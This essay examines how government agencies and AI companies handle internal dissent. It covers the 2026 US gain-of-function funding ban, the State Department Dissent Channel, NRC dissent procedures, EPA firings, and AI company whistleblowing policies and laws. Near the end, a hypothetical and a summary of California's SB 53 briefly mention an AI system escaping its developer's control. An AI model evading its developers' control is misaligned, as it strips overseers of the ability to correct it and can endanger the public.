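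To decide which projects the order covered, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed those that might qualify, then removed the ones they did not consider dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH called the staff's judgement inappropriate. Specialists who thought a project harmless now struggled to get a hearing at NIH, as scientists who doubted the research had a decade earlier.

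The critics were not getting what they wanted either. The new policy missed its September 2025 deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the policy before losing his contract in August, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing".

The administration finally released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 28 July 2026. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms.

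Researchers must first judge in writing whether their own proposal might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, they prepare an assessment with a committee at their institution. A single independent body then reviews the proposal for the whole government and advises the funding agency, which makes the decision. Researchers must also submit a plan to reduce the risks, which has to show how they will avoid doing dangerous gain-of-function research, not how they would do it safely. This is a rare official rule that treats some research as wrong in purpose.

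The rule is not absolute, however. Under another footnote, reviewers are to weigh possible medical countermeasures against the harm to society, which brings the old argument about benefits back into the definition of banned research. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so many will probably avoid borderline work rather than find out how officials interpret the footnote.

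Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said in a *Science* article that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The Chinese site 虎嗅网 carried a translation of the *Science* article in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which reported that 40 projects NIH had paused in 2025 would remain paused, about half of them on tuberculosis.

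Funding agencies had 120 days from 20 July to tell institutions how to apply the policy. That deadline passed in mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still described the flagged NIH projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements.

### Did the critics win the argument?

The critics won much of what they wanted before 2025. The Obama administration had funded the work, but suspended it three months after the Cambridge statement. That summer's accidents probably mattered at least as much as the statement, but they supported what the critics had been saying about laboratories. The board then agreed that some experiments should not happen, and the 2024 policy widened reviews, as critics wanted, on terms that many defenders of the research could accept.

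The ban itself owes more to political power than to the critics' arguments. A new president imposed it without a new assessment of the risks, and it replaced an untried compromise. Its effect on tuberculosis projects is particularly hard to explain by the critics' reasoning. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate depended on a virus that could spread too fast to contain, whereas tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it.

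Party alone does not explain the change, because the pause ended during Trump's first term and he ordered the ban in his second. In between, the pandemic made the danger of a laboratory accident vivid to voters who had never heard of the ferret experiments. Some critics also gained influence inside the government. Parker, who had chaired the advisory board, led the drafting of the 2025 order, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The independent review body addresses critics' long-standing complaint that agencies were judging projects they wanted to fund.

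The goal has changed only for research funded by the US government. The policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require legislation, and other countries can continue to fund the experiments. A later president could also withdraw the policy as abruptly as Trump withdrew the one before it. Critics who want the ban to last therefore have to persuade Congress, and probably many of the virologists who opposed them in 2014.

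## Dissent procedures and ombuds offices in US government agencies

Most critics of gain-of-function research argued from outside the agencies that funded it, but some federal employees have an official way to object to the policies they carry out. The State Department's Dissent Channel covers foreign policy rather than research, but it is a rare permanent procedure that lets staff challenge a goal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, answers dissenters more thoroughly but on a narrower range of subjects.

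### The Dissent Channel

In 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter to the secretary of state opposing the invasion of Cambodia. After the letter leaked, President Richard Nixon telephoned a senior official to demand that the State Department fire everyone who had signed. The department did not fire them. In February 1971 it gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement without penalty, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel* by Sara Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holly Holzer, who used to oversee the channel.

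At first nobody had to act on these statements, and the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected. In April 1972 the department formally created the channel and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for replies. According to a more critical history in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the Nixon administration oversold the channel to the public as a way for ordinary diplomats to have influence, because it wanted to improve its reputation.

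The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) allows any US citizen employed by the department or the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to file a message, but excludes contractors, retirees and foreign nationals. This excludes most of the local staff at embassies. Local staff made up about two-thirds of the workforce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017).

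The message must concern a substantive question of foreign policy. Complaints about fraud, waste or broken rules go to the inspector general. This is almost the reverse of an ordinary complaints system, which handles misconduct rather than disagreements over policy. Berndt and Holzer confirm that staff have used the channel to oppose a "policy, strategy, or goal".

State Department employees should try the usual channels before sending a Dissent Channel message, but they need nobody's approval to send one, and an ambassador who disagrees with the message must still forward it promptly. The Policy Planning Staff gives copies to the secretary of state and a few others. It must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Supervisors may not mention the message unfavourably in the author's evaluation, and anyone who retaliates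 or reveals the author's identity faces discipline.

The channel's rules do well on scope, protection and the duty to reply, but the channel has no power to change a decision. Outsiders can rarely see how staff have used it, because the department keeps the messages confidential and the ones it declassified in 2018 were decades old. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The number peaked at 33 in 1977 and was only five in 1983. In 1984, the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reported that many officers said they were afraid to use the channel. The head of the Foreign Service thought the decline might be a sign of success, and the count alone cannot show which explanation is right.

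### What became of the messages

The most famous message was sent before the channel officially existed. In April 1971, American staff in Dhaka, then in East Pakistan, protested their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killing of civilians, which they called "selective genocide". Archer Blood, the consul general, sent their telegram to Washington. Nixon was friendly with Pakistan's president and needed Pakistan for his opening to China, so the policy stayed the same, and the administration had Blood reassigned to Washington. Berndt and Holzer add that the telegram won support inside the department and helped create the channel.

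In June 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government to push it into serious negotiations. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but President Barack Obama did not order the strikes. President Trump bombed a Syrian air base in April 2017 in response to a chemical attack, and there is little reason to think the diplomats influenced his decision.

Nearly 1,000 employees endorsed a message in January 2017 against Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. They had passed the draft around electronically, and it soon leaked. The White House told officials who disagreed to quit, according to a *New York Times* headline cited in *Stifling Dissent* (2020). This was hard to reconcile with the department's promise that nobody would suffer for using the channel. The administration revised the ban because courts had blocked it, not because of the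 message, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version in 2018.

The message that 23 embassy staff sent from Kabul in July 2021 was a conduct challenge. They warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the department to start evacuation flights by 1 August for Afghans who had helped the United States, but they did not ask President Joe Biden to cancel the withdrawal. The White House announced evacuation flights the day after the staff sent their message, too soon for it to have been the main cause. Kabul fell on 15 August. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told senators that he had read the message and taken it into account. Members of the House could read it only in 2023, after a subpoena and a threat to hold him in contempt.

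The Congressional Research Service found one message that did seem to affect policy, a leaked 1992 protest about Bosnia. Some people credit it with helping to bring about the 1995 Dayton peace accords, but the intervening years also included a change of president and the massacre at Srebrenica, so the message was at most one influence among many. Berndt and Holzer think the channel has more effect than the famous cases suggest, because messages can delay a policy, adjust it or prompt a review. Their view is plausible, though their recent examples are still classified and both worked for the department.

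The largest recent challenge over purpose came in March 2025, when diplomats and aid workers used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID. More than 700 people signed the message, according to NDTV's *US Diplomats Join Letter To Marco Rubio To Protest Dismantling Of USAID*. The administration still closed the agency that July. Ten of the people who wrote the message won an award for constructive dissent from the diplomats' professional association, which credited them with prompting congressional inquiries. One winner, Andrea Capellán, told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the secretary of state had publicly denied that the message existed. A ban on reprisals also protects employees less when their whole agency is about to close.

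The channel still existed, at least formally, in January 2026, when a State Department rule on public statements mentioned it. But in April 2025, the State Department (2025) had marked as "under review" the sections of its manual on the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum, the two offices that are supposed to answer the messages and check that the answers are fair.

### How the nuclear regulator answers its own staff

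NRC employees who help to write or review a draft can formally decline to endorse it, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) set out these steps for the second procedure:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor. If that fails, they may write up their opinion during working hours. A manager can file it on behalf of someone who wants confidentiality.
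2. A programme manager checks that the opinion concerns an established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission.
3. The head of the relevant office or region, or a deputy, becomes the decision-maker. The employee has a say in choosing a panel of colleagues who know the subject.
4. The panel reports to the decision-maker, who gives the employee a decision with reasons. The target was 135 working days from start to finish.
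5. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The target for an appeal was another 77 working days.
6. The employee can ask the agency to publish the file, with redactions if necessary.

A diplomat who dissents is entitled to a reply, but an NRC employee also gets an investigation and an appeal. Employees must still carry out tasks that follow from the final decision, even if they think it wrong. An engineer can use the process to argue that the agency should not have approved a particular reactor, or that one of its policies is unsafe. But someone who thinks no reactor is safe enough is objecting to the law that requires the NRC to license them, which a panel of colleagues cannot change.

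Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that recently studied faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. In 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion saying that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed they could withstand the shaking. The agency concluded in 2014 that earlier analysis of a larger fault nearby already covered the danger. The Associated Press obtained his opinion that August, and the executive director rejected his appeal in September. Peck had received a detailed answer, but it took more than a year. The reactors kept running, and he kept a job at the agency, as an instructor in Tennessee.

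Delay can also make an answer useless. After an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the owner asked for permission to run the reactor for up to 62 days with only one such generator, although the licence allowed ten days. The NRC agreed, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval, as Lochbaum (2017) recounts in *NRC's Decision Making*. Even if the agency had met its target of 135 working days, or about six months, a decision on the dissents would have come long after the 62 days ended.

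It is hard to establish how often the procedures change a decision. In 2018 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected more than 400 concerns about them and found that the agency's tracking data could confirm the complaints about delay but not the others. The people he interviewed widely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing (Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*). That commitment may be sincere, but it would not comfort a critic who wants to stop something. In a recent case, NRC staff noted in a paper on reactor inspections that there was a non-concurrence about the test for deciding which findings are more than minor. The commissioners approved the new criteria in March 2026 (Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*).

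Some staff also fear the consequences of speaking up. In a 2015 survey, 68 per cent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 per cent had heard of somebody who met with a negative reaction in the past year, according to an internal study made public by the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The study also included a 2016 survey of people who had filed opinions. All respondents felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion, Utility Dive reported, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, conceded that there may have been only one. In Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), an agency spokesman cited as a counterexample the chief of the risk analysis division, who had filed a formal objection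 and kept his job, though a division chief probably has less to fear than a junior inspector.

Both procedures still operate, but the NRC sped them up in March 2026. It now aims to resolve a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 working days and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21. Staff start about ten or fewer cases a year, and the agency will rank each by safety importance before deciding how much effort to spend on it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A 2024 law required the NRC to keep the effect of dissent on its schedules proportionate to the safety issue.

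The new targets would have helped at Palo Verde, where an answer within 21 working days could have come while the reactor was still running on one emergency generator. They suit a case like Peck's less well, because a panel could hardly review a dispute about earthquake faults in a month, and he and the agency disagreed about how important the danger was. If the first ranking is wrong, the case may never get the review that would reveal the mistake.

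### What an ombuds office can do

Staff who are not ready to file anything can often talk to an ombuds office first. The International Ombuds Association, the main professional body, expects these offices to be impartial, confidential, informal and independent of the ordinary chain of command. An ombuds should not reveal who came to them or what was said without permission, unless there is an imminent risk of serious harm. Ombuds offices do not conduct formal investigations, make binding decisions or accept official complaints on the organisation's behalf, so anyone who needs a formal record or has a legal deadline must also complain elsewhere.

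The NIH opened an ombuds office in the late 1990s, and it became known for helping scientists with disputes over authorship, data and supervision. If a scientist there decides that the agency should stop funding a certain kind of virus research, the ombuds can explain the available procedures and help the scientist prepare an argument. With permission, the ombuds can also tell the director that several people share the concern without naming them, which could be very useful to someone who is frightened.

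An ombuds cannot rule that research should stop, and having that power would damage the office. Supporters of the research would no longer think it impartial and would have good reason not to confide in it. A fair ruling would also require evidence that both sides could examine, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of confidentiality. The signatories of the Bethesda Declaration wanted NIH's director to reverse his decisions, so they had to address someone with the authority to do that.

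The NRC's 2018 review recommended creating an ombuds office, noting that NASA, the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre and the company Pfizer all had one. Harrison expected the office to produce more creative and informal solutions. Such solutions are likely when two engineers disagree about how to word a report, since each can concede a little, but there may be no compromise to reach with someone who thinks the project should not exist.

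### Sincere critics and devil's advocates

Some organisations try to get the benefits of dissent by asking somebody to argue the other side. During the Vietnam War, Under Secretary of State George Ball sincerely opposed escalation, but President Lyndon Johnson's circle came to treat him as its official devil's advocate. This let his colleagues feel they had heard the case against the war without taking it very seriously.

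The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a real dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people also favoured a low award. In some groups another person, B, agreed with them. In others B argued for a high award, either as B's own opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had programmed all the arguments beforehand, so both kinds of dissenter used identical words. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were the participant's own and how many repeated what others had said.

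*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for what they already believed. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed when they heard either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three. Even the devil's advocate who believed the argument was less effective, so being assigned the role seems to have been enough to weaken its effect.

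Later work complicates this. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied three-person groups deciding how to divide money between two options. Groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing option when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role can apparently help a group use disagreement it already has. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate rarely found the right one, while groups that initially disagreed did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong.

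These experiments support keeping real critics in a group, but the groups were small and had little at stake, and the dissenter did not threaten anyone's career or budget. The hiring problem also had a correct answer. None of the studies tested what happens when a dissenter says the group should abandon its task, which might make people think harder or simply make them angry.

### The EPA declaration

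On 30 June 2025, staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "Declaration of Dissent" accusing the administration of "recklessly undermining" the agency's mission. Like the NIH staff who had written to their director three weeks earlier, they were defending an official goal against their own leaders. They objected to the weakening of pollution, climate and health rules and to political interference in science. The Associated Press' *EPA fires employees who publicly criticized agency policies under Trump* (2025) reports more than 170 signatories, while Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) reports nearly 300.

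In early July the EPA put about 140 employees on leave. A day earlier, an agency lawyer had warned senior legal officials against retaliation, according to emails described in *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026), by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER). PEER represents some of the staff, so it is not a neutral source, but the emails came from the agency through a records request.

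The EPA fired at least eight signatories on 29 August and suspended others. A spokeswoman said that supervisors had decided each case individually and that the declaration contained misleading information. Government Executive later counted around 15 dismissed employees, seven of them still on probation, and reported that the agency had justified its choices by saying that those dismissed worked in "public-facing" roles.

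Six of the dismissed employees appealed that December to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases. Bloomberg Government's *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB* (2025) reported that they alleged violations of free speech and retaliation for their perceived political loyalties. The free speech claim matters for challenges to an agency's purpose because federal whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe they are exposing a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public health, but not those who simply oppose a lawful policy.

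The Constitution gives public employees some protection when they speak as citizens on matters of public concern, though a court can decide that the government's interest in running its workplace outweighs their interest in speaking. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that this protection does not cover what employees say as part of their jobs. The EPA staff had signed as private citizens, which should help them. A colleague who put the same objections in an official memo might have a weaker constitutional claim, even though managers usually prefer to hear criticism privately.

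Staff at other agencies who signed similar letters fared better. PEER noted in May 2026 that neither NASA nor the National Science Foundation had disciplined anyone for signing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had put more than a dozen signatories on paid leave for eight months but had since reinstated them. Nobody at the EPA could have predicted from the declaration's text how the agency would respond to signing, because the response depended so much on who ran the agency. The dismissals still stood on 30 June 2026, a year after the declaration, when senators sent a letter demanding that the EPA reverse them (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026).

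## What AI companies' reporting policies and the law allow employees to contest

The EPA staff could at least argue that the Constitution protected their letter. Employees of private AI companies usually cannot, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private employers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff also work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could then lose large future payouts. What employees can safely contest therefore depends mainly on their employer's written policy and a few new laws.

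### What the companies have put in writing

OpenAI first published its reporting policy in October 2024, after a scandal over agreements that discouraged former employees from criticising it. In the January 2026 version, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes misconduct from "AI safety concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities, and new risks from more capable models. The definition is broad enough that an employee can raise a safety concern without pointing to a broken rule.

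OpenAI promises less to people who raise safety concerns than to those who report misconduct. It investigates credible reports of misconduct, aims to acknowledge them within two business days and normally sends an update within 30 days. It reviews safety concerns without a deadline and does not consider these reviews formal investigations. The Compliance team consults experts, may pass the concern to senior executives, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, and tells the employee when the review has ended. OpenAI explains this approach by saying that people can disagree about safety in good faith, so not every concern will end to the employee's satisfaction.

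Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to use as its models become more dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders, had been campaigning for companies to publish such policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff were to report to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to the company's president if the report concerned that executive. In February 2026, Anthropic added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Anthropic handles other misconduct under a broader internal policy. Staff can also suggest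 safety improvements in a general forum, and Anthropic has an emergency channel for harmful uses of its services.

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblower policy of its own, but Google's code of conduct lists channels for complaints and forbids retaliation. Meta keeps its main policy internal, and in mid-2026 it was still writing a protocol for reporting catastrophic danger and breaches of its AI safety framework. xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has not published a policy either. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said it had not done so because its policy "only applies to xAI employees", though almost any company could give that reason.

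Microsoft has a separate route for objections to how people use its products. In November 2025, after staff protested against the Israeli military's use of its cloud services, the company's president, Brad Smith, announced a "Trusted Technology Review" option in the internal reporting portal, which employees can use anonymously. This is probably the closest any of the six companies comes to a channel for challenging the purpose of research, though an employee who objects to one customer's use of a technology may not object to building it.

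| Company | What staff may report | To whom | Anonymous? | Deadline for a reply | Protection | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misconduct; any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance or a hotline; safety concerns go to Compliance if ordinary discussion fails | Yes | Misconduct: 2 business days, then an update within 30 days. Safety: none | Ban on retaliation for good-faith reports | None |
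| Anthropic | Suspected breaches of its scaling policy; other misconduct under an internal policy | The executive in charge of the scaling policy, among others | Yes | None found | Ban on retaliation | None |
| Google DeepMind | Breaches of Google's code of conduct | Several internal channels | Unclear | None found | Ban on retaliation, including for outside workers | None |
| Meta | Breaches of its code of conduct; AI dangers under a protocol still in preparation in mid-2026 | A hotline; AI reports would reach the chief AI officer | Yes | None found | Ban on retaliation | None |
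| Microsoft | Misconduct; concerns about how people use its technology | Internal reporting portal | Yes | None found | Ban on retaliation | Yearly statistics |
| xAI | Policy not public | Not public; the company says staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats | Unclear | None found | The company says it forbids retaliation | None |

Companies elsewhere fairly often publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 per cent did, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that do so. Anthropic has informally shared some figures with METR, an outside evaluator. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

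### Hotlines, but apparently no ombuds offices

None of the six companies appears to have an ombuds office. The Future of Life Institute asked companies who could receive reports and listed "ombudsperson" as a possible answer. Only OpenAI and one other company answered the question, and neither chose it.

The index nevertheless gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ten out of ten for an "Ombudsperson Channel", because it counts a reporting line run by an outside contractor as one. Such a line helps people hide their identity, but it is meant to pass reports to the company rather than advise people in confidence, as an ombuds does.

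AIWI's Third Opinion service is a partial substitute for an ombuds. An insider sends a question through an anonymous online tool, and AIWI helps find independent experts who can answer it. The insider does not have to reveal confidential information or even name their employer, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. This could help a researcher work out whether a worry is reasonable. But unlike an ombuds, the outside experts cannot tell the head of research that several team members share the worry.

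### The safety index grades

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices for the July 2026 index. The governance and accountability grade covers whistleblowing and company structure. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The index did not include Microsoft.

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing arrangements from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as a bad policy. It also counted companies' answers to its survey, which is how Google scored higher than OpenAI without publishing a full policy.

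Some of the scores are hard to defend. OpenAI got no points for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with the people handling their case, although its policy describes this. It got full marks for prompt replies, but its deadlines apply only to misconduct. Differences of a few tenths therefore mean very little. The gaps shared by all the companies are more informative. None scored any points for tracking how well its system works or for watching for retaliation in the year after a case closes. None of the 29 criteria covers whether an employee may object to the company's goals, so even a perfect score would not show that a company allows such objections.

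A decent policy may also be a poor guide to how a company treats its critics. The institute thought Meta's written protections were reasonable, but that Meta undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy. After she published a memoir about the company, an arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

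### What insiders know about their own policies

AIWI's founders consulted about 170 governance researchers and some insiders, and the organisation also anonymously surveyed people at frontier AI companies. Most respondents did not know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy, according to a summary of the results by Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution. About half doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none were confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it effectively.

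A campaigner ran this survey, and Labenz has donated to AIWI. The people who answered were probably more worried than their colleagues, and the unanimous answer about regulators suggests a small or unusual sample. The result about policies is easier to believe, because worried employees have more reason than others to find out what their employer promises. If most of them had not done so, their colleagues may know even less.

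Even asking about a company's whistleblowing procedures can seem risky. One respondent wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if somebody took the training on these procedures.

A newer survey should be more informative. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so the survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not rank the companies.

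### When the law protects a report

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI warns that at-will employment terms usually leave managers free to act as they like unless a policy clearly creates legal rights. AIWI also notes that the main federal law protecting financial whistleblowers from retaliation does not cover people who report only internally.

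AIWI cites figures from the US securities regulator showing that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the regulator documented involved people who had reported internally first. Legal protection is therefore important for anyone who follows their company's advice to speak to it first. The figure does not show that internal reporting is a mistake, because about three-quarters of those who successfully reported to the regulator had also started internally, and a company can rarely punish somebody it has not identified.

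California's law on frontier AI, *SB 53*, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions work as follows:

1. The law protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not automatically cover everyone who works on a model.
2. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.
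3. The employee can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate, and an employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees.
4. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal process for concerns of this kind and update the reporter every month.
5. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused.
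6. From 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised totals for the reports received from covered employees.

These duties would fill some of the gaps in the table. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though the company may provide them in practice. OpenAI does let all staff use the anonymous line, not just covered employees. Illinois has passed similar protections.

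In comments to a California policy group, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) argued that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strict ones. Existing whistleblower laws that cover more than illegal conduct protect reports based on how serious and likely the danger is. SB 53 sensibly takes a similar approach, so an employee can be protected even if the company has followed every rule. But the employee still has to identify a specific danger, which is difficult for someone who objects to the direction of a whole line of research.

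In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. They can report to the authorities without telling their employer first, but the law protects them if they go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has had an online reporting tool that lets insiders send evidence and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

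The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect people who report AI-related violations or serious dangers. Congress had not passed it by January 2026, according to AIWI.

The White House preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". One of its four commitments is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

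*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) objects that companies under a voluntary system share only what they want to. The commentary notes that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after signing, in a dispute over their handling of confidential information. An independent auditor could still help worried staff, for example by checking whether a company follows its own reporting policy, but cannot give them legal protection.

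### An objection to automated AI research

Suppose a researcher at one of these companies builds systems that design and run AI experiments with little human help, but has come to believe that nobody should automate AI research, because people would gradually lose the ability to understand and correct what the systems produce. The researcher wants the company to stop pursuing this automation, but the company has broken no rule, and the researcher knows of no catastrophe that is likely to happen soon.

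At OpenAI, the researcher could describe this as a safety concern, because the definition of one includes possible harm to society. The company would expect them to raise it in ordinary discussions first. It also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intentions, sound reasoning and proper debate. If they did, the company says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

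If the researcher still wanted to go further, Compliance would review the report with experts to establish whether the right people were making the decision with enough information, not whether the decision was right. They could close the case if they found that the concern "raises a business or policy decision" that the right people had already considered. An argument that the leadership had missed would have a better chance, because it would be evidence that the decision-makers lacked information, and Compliance could send it as far as the board committee. Either way, the policy would protect the researcher from retaliation for a good-faith report, but it would give them no right to a reasoned answer and no stated way to appeal. By contrast, a diplomat who uses the State Department's Dissent Channel is supposed to get a substantive reply.

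Under Anthropic's published policy, the researcher could report that the company had passed one of the scaling policy's thresholds for automated AI research without adding the promised safeguards. The policy doesn't cover the belief that nobody should do the research, because that isn't a report of a breach. The researcher could post the objection in the general forum, where colleagues might take it seriously, but Anthropic describes the forum as a place for suggesting safety improvements. The broader internal policy might help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that their internal policies cover credible safety concerns even where nobody has broken a specific policy, though an objection to the entire research programme would stretch that description.

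Google's code of conduct would be of little use to the researcher unless they could show a violation. Meta's planned protocol would require the report to concern a breach of the company's safety framework or a specific danger. If a report that met neither condition were still accepted, it would reach the chief AI officer, who has far more power over the research than a compliance officer but is also likely to have supported it. Microsoft's review option seems better suited to an objection about a customer than one about the company's own research. xAI has published too little for a researcher to know how it would handle an objection.

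SB 53 would probably not apply. A researcher who builds the automated systems may not be a covered employee, because someone else may be responsible for assessing their risks. Even a covered employee would need evidence of a specific and substantial danger. That would change if the researcher found, for instance, that a particular system had tried to escape its restrictions and could plausibly cause deaths on the scale the law requires. By then, the company would already have built the system the researcher had wanted to prevent.

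European law would not help much either. The AI Office could receive the report, but the AI Act does not ban automated AI research and largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. The proposed American law would still have required the report to concern a violation or a serious danger. Under the White House accord, the researcher might persuade the company's auditor to examine the company's safety controls, but an auditor who found them excellent would have no reason to recommend ending the research.

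One reasonable argument for leaving the law this way is that if it protected every disagreement about strategy, a company could struggle to dismiss an employee who refused to accept its decisions. But a company could promise to protect researchers who question its strategy, and to give them a reasoned reply, without giving them control over the outcome. OpenAI already offers the protection, and replying would take little work if it had debated the question as thoroughly as it assumes in its policy.

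The researcher could instead take the argument to the public. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid except in legally protected disclosures. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses except in some mutual agreements. A former employee could probably say that automated research should stop, but might have to leave out the internal details that would make the warning persuasive.

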